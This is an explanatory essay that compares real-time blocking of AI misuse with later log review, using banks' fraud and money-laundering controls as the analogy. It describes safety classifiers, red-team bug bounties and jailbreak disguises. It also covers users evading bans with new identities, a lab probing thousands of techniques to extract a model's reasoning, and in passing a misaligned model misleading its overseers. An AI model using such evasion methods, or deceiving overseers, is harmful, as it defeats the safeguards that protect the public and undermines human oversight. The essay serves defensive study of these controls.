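# Blocking AI misuse in real time or detecting it afterwards, judged by the record of financial-crime monitoring

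## How AI companies and banks watch for misuse

AI companies monitor how people use their models because some users want help with fraud, hacking, weapons or other serious harm. They do this in two main ways. Blocking, or preventive monitoring, means checking a request or an answer while the system is still processing it, and stopping, changing or rerouting it if it looks harmful. Log review, or retrospective monitoring, means searching stored records for misuse after the answers have gone out, and acting on any that is found.

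Banks have used both methods for decades. They score card payments for fraud before approving them, and they search past payments for signs of money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as lawful income. Like an AI company, a bank has to find the few customers who misuse its services among a huge volume of activity that is nearly all legitimate. Banks' experience is therefore some guide to how well each method works, provided each financial control is compared with the AI control it corresponds to.

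### Misuse and misalignment

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. Their example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving its human overseers plausible answers that it knows to be wrong. They call harm a mistake when neither the user nor the system has bad intent, as when a model running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

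The distinction between misuse and misaligned actions matters because the safeguards differ. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards for the model GPT-6 Astra, the company uses model refusals, classifiers and "offline detection and threat disruption" against malicious users. It uses a separate group of classifiers, which check the model's own reasoning and behaviour, against misaligned actions. A real incident could involve both, since a misaligned model might recruit a human criminal. But misuse is the problem with a close parallel in banking, where the suspect is usually a customer, and it raises a similar privacy problem. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that countering misuse requires a company to monitor individual users as well as its own systems.

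Intent is hard to observe, because a toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question. A company can observe only text and activity, so it relies on classifiers, which are automated systems that score text or activity for signs of a given kind of misuse. A high score is evidence of misuse but doesn't prove it, since some harmless requests also score high. When a blocking control stops a harmless request, the result is a false refusal.

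### One request, step by step

Suppose someone using an app built on an AI model asks about a dangerous pathogen. The first control comes before the question, because the AI company can decide who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to vet certain partners for trustworthiness and for the value of their work before adjusting its standard safeguards for them. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for some users. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has marked as potentially high risk.

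The question then reaches the AI company's servers, where a classifier can score it before the model responds. Some checks at this stage are simpler. To detect child sexual abuse material, for example, OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, alongside real-time classifiers.

If the question passes, the model may still decline to answer it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal comes from the model itself, not from the classifiers around it, and OpenAI tests the two separately. For the jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI runs the model without its production safeguards and gives it prompts written to get around refusal training.

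If the model does answer, a classifier can score the answer as it is being generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by the Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes how to do this with a tolerable amount of computation. The researchers replaced their earlier pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. The context helps because some answers look harmless until they are read alongside the question.

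Running a good classifier on every word is expensive, so the researchers put a cheaper one in front of it. In one version, the first classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second. It screened all traffic and passed roughly a tenth of it to the second. In a later version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while answering, so it adds almost no cost.

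What happens after a high score varies. In its guide for developers, OpenAI sets out a ladder of responses:

- It may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the answer passes, the user sees it a little late. If not, the user sees none of it.
- After a high-confidence violation it may block the individual user from its models. To make this possible, the app's developer attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that stands for one end user without revealing a name.
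- If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

According to the guide, OpenAI blocks individual identifiers mainly for suspicious biological and chemical activity, and it cannot currently unblock them. A legitimate user blocked by mistake therefore loses far more than one answer.

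Log review can begin once the answer has been sent. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic called this stage asynchronous monitoring and justified it on the grounds that no one is waiting for a reply, so the company can use more computation than it could in real time. A small model would scan the stored conversations and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, and human reviewers would handle the cases that need judgement. The company would then use the findings to retrain the real-time classifiers. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding and has since rewritten the surrounding policy, but the plan's division of labour is a clear example of the general design.

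Log review also allows cross-session monitoring, in which a user's requests are judged together, over time and across linked accounts, instead of one at a time. Both depend on a log, but some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the AI provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them.

A check counts as blocking if it finishes before the user receives the answer, even if it delays the answer by half a minute. Any later check is log review, which can at most stop the next request.

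### How a bank screens card payments

Card-fraud screening is the financial control that most resembles blocking. When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends details such as the amount, the merchant and the time through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software compares these with the cardholder's usual spending and with known patterns of fraud, then scores the payment for fraud risk. This takes a fraction of a second, because the customer is waiting at the till. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores. For scores in between, particularly online, it may ask the customer to confirm the payment with a code or in an app.

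The bank usually finds out later whether it was right to allow or block a payment. A cardholder who sees a strange charge will complain, and one whose card is declined may call to ask why. The bank can feed both kinds of correction back into its model.

Sanctions screening is a form of blocking in which a bank compares the names on a payment with official lists of people and organisations it may not deal with. If it finds a possible match, it holds the payment until someone has checked the name, even if the payment looks otherwise ordinary.

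### How a bank looks for money laundering

Transaction monitoring is a bank's automated search of customers' payments for signs of money laundering, usually after the payments have gone through. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes it in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* as part of a wider effort that includes customer due diligence. Due diligence means checking who a customer is and what they are likely to do, both before and during the business relationship. Without that knowledge, the bank has little basis for judging a payment unusual.

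The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets the international standards. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, stresses that the FATF standard requires banks to report suspicious transactions, "but notably not to stop" them. He also finds the standard ambiguous. One recommendation requires banks to check that payments are consistent with what they know of the customer, and another requires them to report suspicion, but a payment can be out of character without being suspicious. Of the 24 jurisdictions whose rules Redhead compared, about 80% required the consistency check, and only about a fifth required banks to search for suspicious or unusual activity as such.

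The bank first carries out the payment, and the payment data then goes to a monitoring system, usually in daily, weekly or monthly batches. Redhead describes two main ways of searching it. A rules-based system looks for set patterns, such as a burst of transfers or a run of payments that add up to a round sum. A behavioural system compares customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers. Rules are more common, and many banks combine the two. One familiar target is structuring, which means splitting one transaction into smaller ones so that none reaches a reporting threshold.

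Whatever the system picks out becomes an alert, a case for further review. At the largest banks, the alert can pass through three levels of staff:

1. The first level closes the obvious false alarms.
2. The second level examines what remains and judges whether there are real grounds for concern.
3. The third level investigates with more time, better tools and sources from outside the bank. Its staff can close the case, send the customer's file for a fresh due-diligence review, or recommend a report to the authorities.

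In the United States that document is a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file when it suspects financial crime above certain amounts. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, puts the general threshold for suspected money laundering at $5,000. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.) The bank does not have to prove or even identify a crime, because investigating is law enforcement's job. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect.

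The 30-day deadline for filing a report starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious. The FFIEC does not count the software's alert as detection, because an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one just as criminal proceeds can. If the software checks transactions in monthly batches and its alerts then wait in a queue, the report may arrive months after the money moved.

The SAR goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Police and prosecutors may or may not use it. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed, and the account may stay open. Law enforcement sometimes asks a bank to keep a suspect's account open, but the bank decides whether to do so.

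These arrangements may change. FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule in April that would let institutions concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk activity. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, still described the overhaul as a proposal in late October. Transaction monitoring can also happen in real time. Redhead found a small but growing number of financial technology firms that do this and hold suspicious payments while they investigate. The Wolfsberg Group also suggests that banks could turn some of their detective controls into preventive ones, once they understand which risks lie behind their most useful reports.

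### Matching the controls

| AI control | Nearest financial control |
|---|---|
| Classifier that scores prompts and answers in real time | Card-fraud scoring |
| Blocklist of known abuse material | Sanctions screening |
| Automated scan and human review of stored conversations | Transaction monitoring and alert review |
| Cross-session monitoring | Behavioural monitoring of a customer's accounts |
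| Vetting of users before they get wider access | Customer due diligence |
| Report to the police or another authority | Suspicious activity report |

The comparison between AI companies and banks is imperfect. Banks are legally required to keep payments as standard records and to report suspicious ones. AI providers handle prompts, which are free text and can reveal intimate thoughts, and de Mello Barreto observed in March 2025 that these providers had no clear duty to report the threats they found.

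### Recall, precision and the base rate

Four quantities are enough to compare any of these controls. The base rate is the share of all activity that is in fact misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that a control catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, and it follows from the other three:

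precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the misuse the control flags, as a share of all activity. The denominator is everything it flags, both harmful and harmless.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are misuse, a base rate of 0.1%. A seemingly good classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would catch 900 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Its precision would therefore be 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms.

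Precision is low here mainly because misuse is rare. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of under 1%. Even perfect recall would raise precision in the original example only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Redhead explains that bankers use "false positive rate" differently, to mean the proportion of alerts that turn out to be false alarms, which is one minus precision. In the example that figure would be about 92%, while the false-positive rate as defined above is 1%. Anyone who compares a bank's figure with an AI company's without converting it will conclude that the bank's system is far worse, when the two might be identical.

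Recall is the hardest of the four to measure, because a control produces no alert for the misuse it misses. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks examine why their software did not flag the activity in SARs that began elsewhere, for example with a tip from branch staff. This gives at best a partial measure of recall, because staff miss some laundering too.

A company can usually raise recall by lowering the score at which its classifier flags a case, but this also produces more false alarms. The Wolfsberg Group thinks that a bank aiming for 100% recall is likely to end up with an ineffective system. How low a company can set the threshold depends on what happens to flagged cases. If a flag blocks an answer, every false alarm is a false refusal. If it only sends the case to a closer check, the user may never notice, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could let their first classifier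 flag many more cases than the second.

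## The case for blocking misuse as it happens

Every false alarm in a blocking system stops a user who did nothing wrong. Supporters of blocking argue that some help causes harm nobody can undo, that a block takes effect without a human reviewer, that it works on users the company cannot identify, and that it makes every attempt at misuse harder, including the attempts that succeed. If these claims hold, a company that relies only on its logs will sometimes discover a serious harm too late to do much more than ban an account.

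### Why stop the answer itself

An AI company cannot take back an answer once its model has given it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a subscriber who used its model Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform still worked because it ran on local computers with other AI models. Users can likewise keep using any code, plans or instructions they saved before a ban. The argument is weaker when misuse needs the model's continuing help, as when a scammer uses it to chat with victims, because cutting off access then also stops the harm.

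A classifier also blocks an answer before anyone reviews the case, whereas an alert at a large bank may pass through three levels of staff before the bank acts on it. Staff can still investigate the request afterwards. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky research on a virus. Staff looked further, partly because the work was meant for a military research institute, and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The drawback is that if nobody reviews a block, a mistaken one goes unnoticed unless the user complains.

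A classifier does not need to know who the user is, and the same case shows why that helps. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A classifier scores the request itself, so a new identity does not affect the score. It also doesn't need a stored record, so a company can run it on the traffic of customers with zero data retention.

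Blocking made things harder for this operator, but only up to a point, because the operator rewrote the service to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. Whether Anthropic's blocks prevented any harm therefore depends partly on what those other models could do.

Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had defeated Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The model answered 74% correctly when asked plainly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32% under the other. The researchers are little reassured, because the difference between the two disguises suggests to them that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

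### How a classifier learns what to stop

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's basic method. It starts with a written set of rules, called a constitution, for what the classifier should stop and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but permit high-school chemistry and questions about household products.

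A language model without safety training then writes examples of both allowed and prohibited requests and answers. The researchers paraphrase and translate these examples and combine some of them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content however a user words it. They also have a model invent new attacks (automated red-teaming) and add those to the training data. To block something else later, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

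In this first design, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier produces a new score estimating whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, although the user may already have read the beginning.

The linear probe that Anthropic later put in front of its classifiers works differently, because it does not read text at all. For each token, the protected model computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight that it has learned, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

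p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off the probe. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without that weighting, training would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

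The researchers estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Including the probe's score improves the result because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, but the first checks only whether the text is about biology.

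When the final score is too high, the system can refuse the request or reroute it to a weaker model. Anthropic chose rerouting for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests at launch, and Opus 5 had taken over by August. Rerouting still gives harmless users a competent answer, and it gives malicious users less help than the stronger model could have. Because a false alarm now inconveniences the user less, the company can set the classifier to trigger more often.

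### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested both generations of classifiers by paying people to attack them. For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The researchers set this goal because a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. Everyone worked on the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An automated grader compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards.

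The participants worked for more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, and filed 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that the unguarded model gave. Under a stricter standard, which required similar detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all of their reports. One report looked at first like a complete success because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

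That version was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, compared with 14% for a model relying on its own refusals. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the first version, not the one with the low refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

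Even imperfect blocking may greatly reduce an attacker's chance of completing a project with many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, as their best participant did. If we simplify their model to ten independent steps that each require a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of completing the project is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer their model only as an illustration. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker who fails at one can try again or look for the answer elsewhere.

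The successor system, from January 2026, passed both kinds of test. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, this time with eight target questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It took 30 hours to find. The table compares the four designs the researchers tested.

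| Design | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair: one classifier for prompts, one for answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

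The clearest gain is in compute. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier, but the final system also uses nearly 29 times less compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

The reduction in false refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the earlier pair had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

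The evidence on security is also thin, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. At the two-classifier cascade's rate they would have found between one and two, so this result cannot show that the probe made the system harder to break. The three newer designs together do look better than the earlier pair, with eight vulnerabilities found in about a million attempts, compared with about 19 at the earlier pair's rate. This comparison is still rough, because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

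A bug bounty can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak of the two-classifier cascade that answered every question in nearly full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results are therefore better evidence about people with limited time than about a well-funded group that can automate its search. Anthropic similarly says in a system card that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

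### More dangerous models, wider blocks

A classifier that covers a narrow subject can have a refusal rate of 0.05%, but Fable 5's classifiers cover far more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its assessments had shown that the model could give malicious users abilities they could not get elsewhere. Holding the model back until a more precise classifier was ready would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

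At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports higher figures for technical work from two independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

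These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.05%, since a session can contain many queries, but most of the difference probably comes from the breadth of the rules. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology questions will block many harmless ones, however accurately it recognises the subject.

Anthropic later narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the constitution to describe the exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update of 7 August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health questions, teaching material and clinical work. The new classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless because they closely resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

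Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, says that the company chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at cyber tasks. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This figure, from the summer, measures recall against a single method that the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence of recall against methods that nobody has reported.

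### Speed, price and accuracy

Businesses that build on someone else's model often have to choose their own filter. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, delay and cost. Some were classifiers built for moderation, and others were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to act as judges.

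The best systems of both kinds detected 93–96% of plainly harmful requests and answers, with no significant difference between the two groups and similarly low false-positive rates. The specialised systems were about five times faster at the median, which matters when a user is waiting. Cost depended more on how a company ran the system than on its type.

The results changed when the researchers disguised the requests with 13 jailbreak techniques. General-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than specialised detectors on three of four datasets, and a lower median false-positive rate. But they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, the two best specialised detectors outperformed the general-purpose models.

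A system that catches 95% of misuse but costs a dollar and takes three seconds per request is impractical for most products. A company can put a cheap filter in front of it, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, but the slow system can then catch only what the filter passes to it.

BELLS-O provides less evidence about false refusals in daily use. Its dataset of requests contains 1,100 harmful examples and 300 harmless ones, and the researchers left out borderline cases, which are the most likely to cause false refusals. With only 300 harmless requests, a single false alarm in one run gives a rate of 0.33%, more than six times the rate Anthropic reports for its production system. The benchmark can identify poor filters but cannot distinguish very good ones from excellent ones at the error rates that matter for a large service. It also leaves out Anthropic's classifiers, since outside developers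 cannot install them separately.

### The researcher confined to weaker models

The best documented example of blocking used against a real user comes from Anthropic's threat report. In May 2026 the company discovered a researcher using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic avian influenza, including changes that could help the virus adapt to mammals. Such research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

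The researcher was in a region where Anthropic does not offer its service. They connected through rented servers in the United States and registered using an address from a privacy-focused email provider and an automatically generated username. Over several weeks they exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Because the biology classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Both are in the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

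This supports the claim that blocking works on people the company cannot identify. The researcher got an account by using a disguise, but still could not get the stronger models' help with this work. However, they carried on with weaker models for weeks, until an investigation and a ban ended their access. The estimate of how little they gained also comes from Anthropic itself.

Confining someone to a weaker model protects the public only as long as that model is weak enough. In another case in the same report, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Opus 5 is also the model Fable 5 falls back to for biology questions. As the fallback models improve, the company will need to tighten their safeguards too.

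### Objections to blocking

Dangerous research and useful research often look the same. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Even researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands employed by Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic found two researchers working on venoms and toxins, largely with stated medical aims, in state-supported programmes that worried the company. Its classifier let most of their requests through by design, because it targets help that would let novices make known weapons. The company concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

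A defender of blocking can reply that a classifier does not have to judge intent. Where the worst outcome is a pandemic, the company can block the whole subject and accept that most of the people it turns away are honest, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Fable 5. But this argument holds only where the possible harm is grave enough to justify so many false refusals. A company that treated every subject this way could not run a useful general service.

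Those refusals mostly hinder scientists. Even after the August update, Fable 5 sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. An average refusal rate doesn't show this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

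Rerouting reduces the harm that blocking does to legitimate users, and vetting can remove much of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This is a reasonable answer for established laboratories, but it gives up one advantage of blocking, which is that the company doesn't have to find out who the user is.

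Some misuse leaves no trace in the text that a classifier reads. In April 2026 Anthropic found a studio that was using Claude to run more than 4,700 artificial personas on over 20 dating apps, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks the personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A classifier that reads a whole conversation can detect a disguised request within it, but not a harmful project that a user has split across separate sessions into requests that each look innocent. This limitation matters less for the gravest subjects, because detailed instructions for a weapon, for example, are dangerous in any app.

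Blocking also lets attackers see immediately which attempts have failed. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would extract the model's private reasoning for use in training a rival system. Most failed, according to Anthropic, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A company can retrain its classifiers on the attacks that got through, but it first has to find those attacks some other way, because the classifiers missed them.

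### Holding back a model until its filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had gone further than widening its blocks and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports the pause and quotes the company's chief executive, Amodei, as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic believes more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on what safeguards developers build and how they test them.

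The decision follows from the argument for blocking. The more a model can do, the more damage a single missed request can cause, so recall that was good enough for one model may be too low for the next. Amodei describes the company's delays as costly, and Anthropic would have had little reason to accept them if it thought that searching the logs afterwards could make up for a weak filter.

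## The case for finding misuse afterwards in the logs

Log review cannot take back an answer, but its supporters argue that a user's intent often shows only when someone reads a request alongside everything else the user has done. They add that because nobody is waiting for a reply, the company can use more computing and gather more evidence on each case, and a mistaken flag does not interrupt a harmless user. Stored records can also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to block. If they are right, a company that relies only on its filters will keep missing misuse that looks innocent one request at a time, or that it never trained its filters to recognise.

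### What context adds

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude look up suppliers, draft requests for price quotes and write tender documents. The purchases were probably for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane, but the user also had Claude write briefings for a director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A classifier that read only a request for a quote would have had no evidence of misuse.

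A thief may also use a company's stolen API key, the code that identifies its software to the AI provider, to attack that company's own systems. Each request can look like one from the company's engineers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary of Anthropic's report, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

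Context does not always settle what a user intends. Anthropic read much of the work of the two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins, including progress reports in which one of them told Claude to be vague about the substances. It still does not assert that either meant harm. It banned them for using Claude from regions where it does not offer it, a violation that is much easier to establish than intent.

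### Time, computing and mistakes

Spending more computing on each case usually means examining fewer cases. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic gives some idea of the trade-off. One offline monitor reads only what the model wrote and covers all the extended-reasoning answers from common agent software. A newer monitor also reads the prompts and checks 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take. According to ai.rud.is, it checks 0.2% of other traffic in which the model uses tools and about 0.02% of the rest. These monitors look for misbehaving models, not malicious customers, but a company searching customers' logs faces the same choice between depth and coverage.

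The claim about mistakes has better support. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, found that the company's safety classifiers wrongly flagged several kinds of harmless request. These included help with CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. When such a request is flagged in the logs afterwards, a reviewer can close the case without the user having lost an answer.

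This advantage ends when the company acts on a flag, so log review is gentler on honest users only if someone checks the evidence before closing an account.

### A second reading of the record

A company can search stored conversations again later, with a better model or a new question. Anthropic had to do this in 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that disabled the blocks also disabled the recording of flags, so no alert could reach a reviewer.

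The transcripts survived, however, and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses.

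The review could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised. It also came so late that if a contractor had obtained dangerous help in the first weeks, Anthropic would not have learned of it for almost a year. But without the transcripts, the company could not have checked at all.

### Clio and the search for unfamiliar misuse

Log review begins with storage, because a company can search only what it keeps. Offline classifiers then score the stored conversations for kinds of misuse that the company already knows about. To find unfamiliar kinds, Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024. It works in five steps:

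1. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user set. Ordinary software counts simpler ones, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
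4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. The analyst explores the clusters on a map, which can show, for example, where Claude refused most often.

An analyst using Clio does not have to say in advance what to look for. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

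When Anthropic studies ordinary use, Clio discards clusters from only a few accounts, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. For safety work, the company drops both protections, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster to its accounts.

In one such search, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff established that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from a few accounts that were reselling access to Claude. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, several of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for matching text, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

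The evidence that Clio finds wholly new kinds of harm is weaker. Anthropic ran it after launching, in October 2024, a model that could operate a computer desktop, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policies already prohibited. The spam network is a better example, because there would have been no grounds for blocking any of its conversations if a filter had judged each one separately.

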